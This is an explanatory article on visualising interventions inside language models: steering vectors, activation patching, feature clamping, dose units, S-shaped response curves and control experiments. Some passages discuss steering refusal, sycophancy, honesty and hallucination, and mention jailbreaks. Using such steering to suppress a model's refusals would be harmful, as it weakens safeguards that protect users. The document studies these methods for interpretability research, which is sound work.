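# Visualising interventions in language models: dose-response plots, phase transitions and interactive circuit diagrams

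## Changing a language model's internal state and measuring the effect

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model calculates these probabilities through many layers of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how such networks produce their outputs, often change some of these numbers partway through a run, let the rest of the computation proceed, and compare the new output with the old one. A deliberate change like this is called an intervention. Researchers usually present the results as curves, heatmaps and diagrams of connected nodes.

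### What happens inside the model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (1,600 in the older model GPT-2-XL), and revises that vector in a long stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in terms of a residual stream, a running state at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

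Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their activations after a linear transformation, and adds the result to the current state. A layer has several such heads. No position can draw on a later one, so in "The Colosseum is in the city of" the state at "of" can take in information from "Colosseum", but never the reverse. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. For a state x at one position, a layer therefore computes:

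x′ = x + Attention(x and the states at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Modern models also rescale the state to a standard size before each of these steps, so the effect of adding a given vector depends partly on how large the state already is.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

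P(Paris) = exp(logit of Paris) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

log( P(Paris) / P(Rome) ) = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of Paris against Rome. Equal changes in log-odds can correspond to quite different changes in probability. Suppose that Paris and Rome are the only tokens with appreciable probability. Raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 takes Paris from 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points. Raising it from 2 to 4 adds 10 points, and raising it from −6 to −4 adds less than two.

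Because layers only add to the stream, the final state is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. The unembedding is linear, so each logit is also a sum of contributions, if we ignore the rescaling. This makes adding a vector to the stream a natural way to change the output in a chosen direction. But later layers respond nonlinearly to the altered state, so doubling the size of the added vector may not double the effect.

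### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers can study an activation without changing it. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text or the output from the activation alone. Another method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding at an intermediate layer to find which tokens the state there is closest to. Both methods are observational, so they establish only correlations.

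*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between probing and intervening with refusal, a model's declining to comply with a request. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, then that layer contains information about refusal, but it may play no part in producing it. Earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal, so that the two are correlated without one causing the other. Overwriting the activation and measuring how often the model refuses can show whether intervening at that layer changes refusal, at least under the conditions tested. A change would not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same intervention would work against new kinds of jailbreak.

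Researchers can't always tell what changing a feature will do from what it appears to represent. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both look like features for "green" on this evidence. Both are active on the same token when the prompt asks for the colour of grass, but only suppressing the first changes the answer, from green to red. The second feature connects mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the prompt asks for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

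Anthropic also checked how often labels mislead in this way, using ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one affected the output on a given prompt. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored the rank of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last). The average score was 0.457 when Claude was given only the texts that activate each feature most, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from random ordering. Adding the tokens each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The sample is small and Anthropic describes the work as preliminary, but the result is a good reason not to infer what a feature does from what activates it.

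### Steering

The simplest intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate the usual way to build v with the concept of code safety. They run the model on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, record the activations at one layer, average them within each set, and subtract:

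v = mean activation on safe prompts − mean activation on malicious prompts

Subtraction removes what the two sets share, and averaging reduces the effect of quirks in individual prompts. On a new prompt, a positive α pushes the state towards the safe set and a negative α pushes it away. The comparison set can contain the opposite of the concept, as here, or random text that lacks it.

All of this assumes that the model represents the concept as a direction, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. The vector v also contains every average difference between the two sets, intended or not. If the safe prompts are also more polite, v will include some politeness. A direction that is good for reading a concept is not always good for steering. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change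 behaviour.

### Patching an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another prompt. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for such experiments, give an example on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and save the activations. The model predicts "Paris".
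2. Run it on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the activation at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the one saved at "Tower" in the source run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. The model now predicts "Paris".

The intervention replaced the layer-20 activation at "um" and left the target prompt's text and its other layer-20 activations unchanged. The model makes its prediction at the last position, "of", which the transplanted vector can influence only through attention in later layers. Those layers must therefore have used information from the vector at "um", either directly or through other positions. In this prompt, the activation from the Eiffel Tower run was sufficient to change the prediction from Rome to Paris.

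That is a claim about one site and one pair of prompts. As Lincroft and colleagues note, it does not establish that the information sits only at that site, or that the same site would matter for a different pair. Researchers need to repeat the patch over many layers, positions and prompts to support either conclusion. The patch also moves a whole vector, with everything the model had computed at "Tower" by layer 20. The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third there. One patch cannot show whether the vector already carries the city or carries the identity of the landmark and leaves later layers to look up the city.

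Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can find. Swapping landmarks will not locate the parts of the model that detect that the sentence is in English, or that it calls for a place name, because those parts do the same thing in both runs. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source could show where the model represents the prompt's language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would locate the parts that select which fact about the landmark to recall.

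A site can also be sufficient without being necessary. To test whether it is necessary for "Paris", one can reverse the patch, moving the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and checking whether "Paris" disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show why the two tests can disagree. Suppose the model outputs "Paris" only if components A and B both carry information about the Eiffel Tower. Moving A alone into the Colosseum run then has no effect, because B still carries information about the Colosseum. A looks irrelevant in this test, even though the reverse patch on A removes "Paris". If either component is enough by itself, moving A into the Colosseum run produces "Paris", but the reverse patch has no effect because B still supplies the answer. Real models have this sort of redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads, other heads can make up for around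 70% of the lost contribution, which makes the disabled heads look less important than they were.

Instead of using a second prompt, researchers sometimes overwrite an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Zero has no special meaning to the model, and the result can be a state that no ordinary text would produce. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score other models' replies, warns that patching in general can create such states and that zeros do so by construction. When the output changes after such an intervention, the change may reflect damage to the model more than the component's role.

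### Setting a feature to a chosen value

A researcher who has already identified a feature can set its activity directly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this in Claude 3 Sonnet, using features from a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a number for how active the feature is. Their largest one had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. The sum is only approximate (it accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations), so they kept the leftover error as a separate term. To set a feature, they replaced its activity f with a chosen value c, left the other features and the error alone, and passed the result on to the next layer. If d is the feature's direction, the whole operation comes to:

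x ← x + (c − f)d

In other words, setting a feature is steering along d, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was.

Templeton and colleagues measured c in multiples of the highest activity they had observed for the feature in ordinary text. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a feature for code errors high on a correct program made the model invent an error message, and setting it to a large negative value on a faulty program made the model give the output the program would have produced without the bug. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range, but at around 100 times the maximum the model tended to repeat a single token indefinitely. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a more modest use, suppressing a Chinese-language feature to stop stray Chinese from appearing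 in an English reply.

It is hard to tell from this work whether features are better than steering vectors for controlling a model. Templeton and colleagues compared a feature with a steering vector built from a few example texts in seven cases. Both worked equally well in two cases, and only the feature worked in the other five. But they had picked cases where the feature was already known to work, and they acknowledge that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better.

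*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) took a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable and applied it to language models. It treated neurons as the intermediate variables and used gender bias as the test case. Activation patching, which older papers also call causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, applies the same idea. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced activation addition, which built its vector from a single pair of prompts. Averaging over many prompts came a year later.

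### Three kinds of picture

A single intervention gives one result, such as the model answering "Paris" instead of "Rome". Pictures become useful when researchers repeat the experiment with variations.

Researchers find out how much an intervention matters by varying its strength, or dose, and plotting the measured output against it as a dose-response curve. The dose is α for steering and the value the researcher sets for a feature. Patching as described above is all or nothing, but it can also have a dose if the researcher moves the activation only part of the way towards its replacement.

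To find out *where* a change matters, researchers make the same kind of change at different places in the model. A heatmap of the Colosseum experiment might have a column for each layer and a row for each token position. Each cell would represent a separate run with one activation patched, and its colour would show how much the patch shifted the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

To show the route information takes to the output, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws attribution graphs, each of which covers one prompt. The nodes are mainly active features from a transcoder (a trained substitute for the model's MLPs), and the edges estimate how much each node contributes to later ones. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".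 Each path runs through features that promote the first letter of its word, then to a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole. A heatmap could show that those three words matter, but not the steps between them and the output. The edges describe the substitute, though, and the original model may work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graphs by perturbing a feature in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

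## The two axes: how strong the change is and what response is measured

Researchers can measure the dose and the response in several ways, and their choices can make the same behaviour in the same model appear as a gentle slope or a sudden jump on a dose-response curve.

### Units of dose

Steering papers usually report the raw coefficient α in h ← h + αv. The step has length |α|‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the norm, or Euclidean length, of the steering vector, so the same α can produce steps of different lengths for different concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors built from different datasets, each the average of many differences between paired activations. The individual differences were of similar length in every dataset, but the averages were not, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, two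 differences of length 10 have an average of length 8.7 if they are 60 degrees apart and of length 5 if they are 120 degrees apart, so a coefficient of 1 would produce a much longer step in the first case.

Dividing v by its own length solves this problem, since α then equals the length of the added vector, but it doesn't account for the size of the state that receives the vector. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activations in a 2-billion-parameter model had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. An added vector of length 30 would be 40% of the state's length at layer 22 but only 16% at layer 24. Gaps between models can be wider. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the same procedure needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes this mainly to different conventions for scaling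 the feature directions. But the paper's formula already divides each direction by its length, so larger activations in Gemma seem a likelier cause.

The usual remedy is a relative dose, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation:

η = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computes the relative dose η from averages. He rescales all the steering vectors at a layer to a common length m and divides by r, the average length of unsteered activations at that layer, so that η = |α|m/r. If m is 5, a relative dose of 0.2 requires α = 1 where r is 25 and α = 4 where r is 100. Because r is an average, a token whose activation is unusually short gets a larger dose relative to its own length than its neighbours do. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling the steering vector to each token's activation h, adding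 α‖h‖ times a vector of length 1.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, calculated the ratio of an unscaled steering vector's length to the activation's length in Qwen3 models of different sizes. The ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Using α = 1 for every model would therefore give one model more than twice the relative dose of another.

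Relative dose also has a geometric meaning. Each attention and MLP step rescales the state before reading it, which removes most information about its length and leaves its direction. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, therefore asks how far an added vector turns the state. If v is at right angles to h, the two form the sides of a right triangle. Writing g for the relative dose and θ for the angle between the new state and v:

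cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

A relative dose of 0.2 turns the state by 11 degrees, a dose of 1 by 45, a dose of 2 by 63 and a dose of 4 by 76. No dose can turn it by more than 90 degrees, so a curve may level off at high doses just because the state is already close to that limit. Liu tested the formula on directions written by single MLP neurons, and it matched the measured angles to two decimal places in six architectures.

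Adding a vector with coefficient α changes both the state's direction and its length, which grows by 41% at g = 1. Later layers then add outputs of roughly ordinary size to this longer state, so each layer turns it less than usual. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that direction carried the concepts studied, while length affected fluency and general performance.

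The same relative dose can have different effects in different models and layers. Liu found that the text degenerated at a relative dose of about 1.4 to 1.7 in Qwen and Llama models but at only 0.31 in Gemma. *Look Before You Steer* multiplies the coefficient by the length of the activation, so the relative doses at layers 22 and 24 were the same. The output still collapsed at layer 24, which the paper attributes to the larger absolute push.

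The length of the activation can also be an awkwardly large unit. In the model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studied, activations were about 244 to 391 long, while the differences between emotional and neutral inputs were 33 to 59 long. One activation length would therefore be about seven times any contrast in the data. The contrast itself can be the unit instead. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) scale their honesty vector so that α = 1 equals the gap between the average honest and the average dishonest response, measured along the steering direction. This unit is easy to interpret, but it differs between concepts. A paper that reports α, ‖v‖ and ‖h‖ lets readers convert between all of these units.

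When researchers set a feature to a multiple of its highest observed activity, as Templeton and colleagues did, a dose of zero switches the feature off. This changes the model wherever the feature was active, so the plot needs a separate reference line for the unmodified model. The size of the change at a given dose also depends on how active the feature already was. If a feature's maximum is 8, a dose of 5 sets it to 40, which adds 40 times the feature's direction to an activation where the feature was inactive, but only 34 times where its activity was already 6. The maximum also depends on how much text the researchers searched, since a larger sample can raise it but not lower it.

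Partial patching measures dose as the fraction t of the way from the original activation a to its replacement b:

h(t) = (1 − t)a + tb

At t = 0 the model is unmodified, and at t = 1 the patch is complete. The path between them is a straight line, which passes closer to the origin than either end if a and b have the same length. When they are at right angles, the midpoint is 29% shorter than the ends. Spherical interpolation avoids this by following an arc. For two activations of equal length separated by an angle ω:

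h(t) = ( sin((1 − t)ω) a + sin(tω) b ) / sin ω

The two paths also turn at different rates. If a and b are at right angles, at t = 0.25 the straight path has turned the state by 18 degrees and the arc by 22.5, so a jump may appear at a different dose on each. When a and b differ in length, a researcher using the arc also needs a rule for how the length changes. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes spherical methods that scale the activation to length 1, move it along the sphere and restore its original length. Applied to a patch, this method would end at a state with b's direction but a's length, which isn't quite a full patch.

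A fraction doesn't correspond to a fixed step size either. Half the distance between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum activations may be a much longer step than half the distance between another pair. Herbster and colleagues use this variation in one of their proposed methods, which moves an activation towards its mirror image on the other side of a boundary between honest and dishonest responses. The same fraction then produces a large correction when the activation is far from the boundary and almost none when it is close.

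*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) uses an angle as the dose, partly because activation lengths grow with depth, which makes additive coefficients hard to tune. The method rotates the activation to a chosen angle within a fixed plane, so 0 degrees does not mean an unmodified model. At 360 degrees the curve returns to its starting point. There is no general conversion between an angle, an interpolation fraction and an additive coefficient.

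Researchers also need to state how many token positions they intervene at, because two curves with the same α are hard to compare if one comes from steering a single token and the other from steering two hundred. Many researchers steer every token the model generates, so a long reply involves many more interventions than a short one. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that a stronger intervention at one position can sometimes approximate the effect on attention's output of weaker interventions at several.

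### Choosing a response

Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that earlier researchers have plotted many things against α, including the probability of single tokens, the difference between two logits, how strongly a trait appears in the text and the loss of general performance. An effect can start at a different value of α depending on the measure, and sometimes it appears on one measure but not another.

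The probability of a token is the easiest to read, but log-odds show changes near 0 and 1 more clearly. For a question with two possible answers, researchers can also convert the logit difference back into a two-choice probability, which Raj uses as his main response:

two-choice probability of A = exp(logit of A) / ( exp(logit of A) + exp(logit of B) )

The two-choice probability leaves out every other token in the vocabulary. If a strong intervention has reduced the probability of A to 0.0009 and B to 0.0001, the two-choice probability of A is still 90%, even though the model will almost certainly output a different token. Plotting the total probability of A and B alongside it helps reveal such cases.

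Some papers summarise the whole curve in one number. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits the average response across a range of doses. The slope is useful for ranking many vectors, but it can be the same for a steady rise and for a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the intervention changes the model's predictions as a whole. If p₀ is the distribution over next tokens in the unmodified model and p the distribution after the intervention:

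KL(p₀ ‖ p) = sum over all tokens of p₀ × log(p₀ / p)

KL is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, and it does not distinguish a desired change from damage. Its shape near zero dose needs some care. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the approximation for a small coefficient c:

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in each direction. Because c is squared, doubling a small dose quadruples the divergence. If a model is evenly split between two tokens, raising the log-odds of one by 0.2 gives a KL of 0.005, and raising them by 0.4 gives 0.02. Every smooth response starts flat on a KL plot for this reason, so a flat start is not evidence that small changes have no effect on the predictions.

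Researchers can also measure overall change by the distance between outputs, such as the Euclidean distance between the final activations, or between the logits, with and without the intervention. Logit distance can be large even when the probabilities stay the same, as when an intervention adds 5 to every logit. To compare whole replies, Herbster and colleagues use a separate model to convert each one to a vector, then compare it with replies from an honest baseline.

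Users of the model will care more about how often its answers show a behaviour. To measure this, researchers generate replies at each dose and have people or another model score them. The results can differ from those of a two-choice test. Raj picked steering strengths that worked on two-choice questions, then had a language model score free-form answers from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, the average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, it was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in *either* direction, whereas a plot of two-choice probabilities would have suggested that the two directions have opposite effects.

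These scores depend on the judge. Raj did not check his judge against human ratings. The automatic judge used by Luo and colleagues failed such a check, with a macro-F1 score of 0.562 (1 would be perfect agreement). Estimating a share of answers also requires many samples. With 24 independent answers and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, large enough to create or hide a modest jump between neighbouring doses.

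A separate measure should track whether the model still works. One option is cross-entropy on ordinary text, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. Raj measured it on Wikipedia text at steering strengths that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within his limit. The steering had still done harm that those benchmarks were not set up to detect. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, rose by 6.6% on average, and generally more at higher relative doses. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average, although with only 64 questions most of the individual falls were within the margin of error.

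Herbster and colleagues use cross-entropy differently, to measure how predictable the steered text is to the *unsteered* model. This works on free-form replies, but repetitive text is very predictable, so a model stuck in a loop could score well. They measured repetition separately and found that it was high in long conversations when they steered every token by the same amount.

### Why a straight line becomes an S-curve

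Let p be the probability of some outcome and L its log-odds. By definition:

L = log( p / (1 − p) )

Taking the exponential of both sides and solving for p gives:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose the log-odds L change linearly with a dose m, so that L = b + am. If a is positive, then as m increases, the probability p stays close to 0 while L is very negative, rises through 0.5 at m = −b/a, where L = 0, and flattens out close to 1. The slope of p against m is a × p × (1 − p), which is greatest at that midpoint, where it equals a/4.

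Take L = −4 + 2m. The last column of the table is the probability of getting five such tokens right in a row.

| Dose m | Log-odds | One token right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

In this imaginary model, each unit of dose adds exactly 2 to the log-odds, but the probability of one token rises fastest around m = 2. This is because the two outcomes are equally likely at that dose, not because anything special happens inside the model.

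How abrupt the curve looks depends partly on the range of the horizontal axis. The probability takes 4.4/a units of dose to rise from 10% to 90%, or 2.2 units here. The curve looks like a vertical step on an axis from −50 to 50 and like a straight line on an axis from 1.5 to 2.5.

Log-odds should be linear in m when a researcher adds mv to the final state, just before the unembedding, if we ignore rescaling. The difference between two tokens' logits then changes by m times a constant, which is the dot product of v and the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors. When the intervention happens earlier, the layers in between respond nonlinearly, and only an experiment can show whether the log-odds stay linear.

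In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue that the probability of a response should often follow an S-shaped curve as the steering dose increases. They assume that a logistic classifier can read the model's belief in a concept from an activation. Adding m copies of the concept's direction d then raises the log-odds by m‖d‖². To test this, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. They also varied the number of examples of the persona's answers earlier in the prompt. In their formula, examples and steering contribute separately to the log-odds, so extra examples lower the dose at which the probability reaches one half without changing the slope.

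The formula predicted the probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98 over five personas. This is good evidence for the S-curve, but the formula held only for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. *Why Steering Works* (2026) likewise describes log-odds that rise roughly linearly at first, then bend and can collapse at large strengths. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, which the formula described better than it did the raw data. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

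When a probability curve seems to jump, it helps to plot the log-odds. If they form a straight line, the line's slope and intercept fully describe the S-shaped probability curve. A sharp bend or break in the log-odds would need another explanation.

### Thresholds created by scoring

Many tests give credit only when every part of an answer is right. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and each has probability p of being right if all the earlier ones are right. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵, shown in the last column of the table. At m = 2, a single token is right half the time and the full answer 3% of the time. At m = 3, the full answer is right 53% of the time. A researcher who tested only whole-number doses and plotted only complete answers could easily report that the ability switches on between 2 and 3.

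Zhao and Ren (2026) give the general rule in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. If each of r steps succeeds with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability q^r, and the slope with respect to q is r × q^(r−1). For large r, this slope is close to zero until q is nearly 1.

In the worked example, five-token scoring moves the midpoint from a dose of 2 to about 2.95. It also sharpens the curve, but only modestly: the steepest slope rises from 0.50 to 0.67 per unit of dose, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes 1.7 units instead of 2.2. With fifty tokens the midpoint moves to about 4.1, but the climb still takes more than 1.5 units. When log-odds are linear in dose, requiring more correct tokens keeps shifting the rise to higher doses but never makes it vertical.

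A hard threshold can make the response curve vertical. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable token. If only two tokens are in contention, the answer on a single prompt changes from wrong to right exactly where the log-odds cross zero, however slowly they are changing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, where a benchmark reports only the probability that an underlying continuous score exceeds some cutoff. It also warns about mixing easy and hard questions. If performance improves on the hard questions but declines on the easy ones, the average can stay flat until the decline stops, then rise as though the improvement had just begun.

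This point became well known through a debate about model size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in large ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth when they were replotted with continuous measures. These plots had model size on the horizontal axis, but all-or-nothing scoring can also make a gradual change look abrupt when the axis is the dose of an intervention.

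Later work has limited the argument without overturning it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, whether or not the measure is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but reports that several continuous measures broke at the same time during the training of small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in the loss on individual examples. According to the review, it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. A smooth curve on a continuous measure is therefore good reason to doubt a jump, but a jump that also appears on a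 continuous measure still needs the further tests that physicists would apply.

Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in steering, with both axes contributing. They steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. The effect grew steadily with model size when they used raw coefficients, a fixed layer and the probability of one first token as the response, which could have been taken as evidence that steerability emerges in larger models. The trend was no longer significant when they used relative doses, chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested them on another, and measured the log-probability of Paris-related words minus that of Tokyo-related words. The effect then rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

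Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend, which seems a bit too strong. When they kept the raw units and the fixed layer and changed only the response and the set of concepts, the estimated slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62 that barely includes zero. Five models are too few to rule out a moderate increase, as the team acknowledges, but their work does establish that the original plot was poor evidence for one.

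### Drawing the plot

A good dose-response plot covers both positive and negative doses. If a direction controls a behaviour, reversing it should usually reverse the effect, whereas damage to the model can push the response the same way on both sides, as with Raj's hallucination scores. Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It moved their measure, a difference between two logits, by 4.23, and the opposite vector moved it by −3.90. Some behaviours are already near their floor or ceiling, so a direction that controls one may show an effect on only one side. Plotting the response in log-odds makes these cases easier to recognise.

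The grid of doses should be fine enough to put several points inside any jump, because joining widely spaced points with a line gives a false impression of what happens between them. Raj used nine doses from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5. In the five-token example, that spacing would put about three points in the climb from 10% to 90%, and steps of 0.25 would put six or seven. It is sensible to start with a coarse grid and add doses where the curve is steepest.

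Researchers also need to show that the *direction* of the change matters, not just its size. The simplest control adds a random vector of the same length. Raj compared each of 109 steering settings with 20 random vectors. On average, the steering vectors raised the two-choice probability of the intended behaviour by 0.124, while the random vectors raised it by almost nothing.

This is a fairly weak test, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any direction of interest, and later layers may hardly respond to it. A stricter control adjusts the length of the random vector until it disturbs predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, as measured by KL divergence. Raj's steering vectors still did much better than random vectors on this test. The same control looked more demanding in the experiment by Luo and colleagues,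 where 5% of the KL-matched random vectors moved the logit difference by at least 2.35, more than half the effect of the real vector. None of the 320 random vectors they tried exceeded the real vector's effect.

Another control rebuilds the steering vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within each pair. This preserves the kind of text that went into the vector but scrambles the labels. It can fail in the opposite way, by producing vectors that are too similar to the original. Luo and colleagues found that four of 320 such vectors outperformed the real one, and all four pointed in much the same direction as it did, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 (1 means identical). They recommend reporting these similarities with the results. On the plot, the control should appear as a band covering many random vectors, since a single one might be unusually weak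 or strong.

A dose-response plot should show a line for each prompt as well as the mean. If the answer flips abruptly on each of ten prompts, but at a different dose between 1 and 3 each time, the mean climbs in ten small steps and looks gradual. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict such variation, since in their theory the dose that most increases a token's probability depends on the prompt. If there are too many lines to read, a sample of them in pale grey is enough to show whether the mean resembles the response to any single prompt.

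Error bars should reflect variation between prompts. Raj uses a paired bootstrap, which resamples the prompts with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each prompt's steered and unsteered results together, and recalculates the average change each time. The middle 95% of these averages gives the interval. This pairing removes the large differences between prompts that exist before steering. Treating many samples from one prompt as separate prompts would make the bars too short.

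If the plot marks a best dose, the researchers should confirm it on data they didn't use to choose it. Raj's behavioural effects averaged 0.125 on the questions he used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. The limits on lost ability were less reliable. Of 24 settings chosen to lower scores by no more than one percentage point on any of the three benchmarks, only nine met that limit on new benchmark questions while also keeping their effect on behaviour. Raj notes that some of the failures may be due to his cautious statistical test rather than a real loss.

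Finally, a second panel with the same horizontal axis should show output quality, for instance cross-entropy on ordinary text or a separate coherence score. Herbster and colleagues accept a steering strength only if coherence stays at or above 90% of the level in their honest baseline. The panel should also give the number of replies left out at each dose, because otherwise the curve will look best at the doses where the model is starting to break. Raj compared free-form answers in groups of three (negative, zero and positive steering) and dropped 12 of 288 groups because at least one reply in each never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, under negative steering of refusal or positive steering of hallucination.

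## What the curves look like as a steering vector gets stronger

Researchers have found that increasing the dose of a steering vector can produce curves that rise and level off, rise and then fall, stay almost straight, or barely change. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different models, measures and dose ranges. Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer the fullest theory of what should happen. They proved their main results for a model much simpler than a transformer, then checked them on real transformers.

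### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model has a vocabulary divided into non-overlapping concepts of equal size, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept. A token follows any context from its own concept with probability a, and any other context with a lower probability b. The model assigns each context a vector, which training can set freely, and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the logits. It has no attention, stacked layers or rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities exactly match those in its data.

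The steering vector v is the usual difference of averages, taken over equal numbers of positive contexts, which belong to the target concept, and negative contexts, which do not. Because everything before the softmax is linear, adding αv raises the logit of a token z by α times a fixed score, plus a constant that is the same for every token and so has no effect:

M(z) = average of log p(z) over positive contexts − average of log p(z) over negative contexts

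For a token in the target concept, M is log(a/b), which is positive. For any other token it is zero or negative. If p(z) is the token's probability without steering, its probability at dose α is:

p(z) × exp(αM(z)) / sum over all tokens of the same expression

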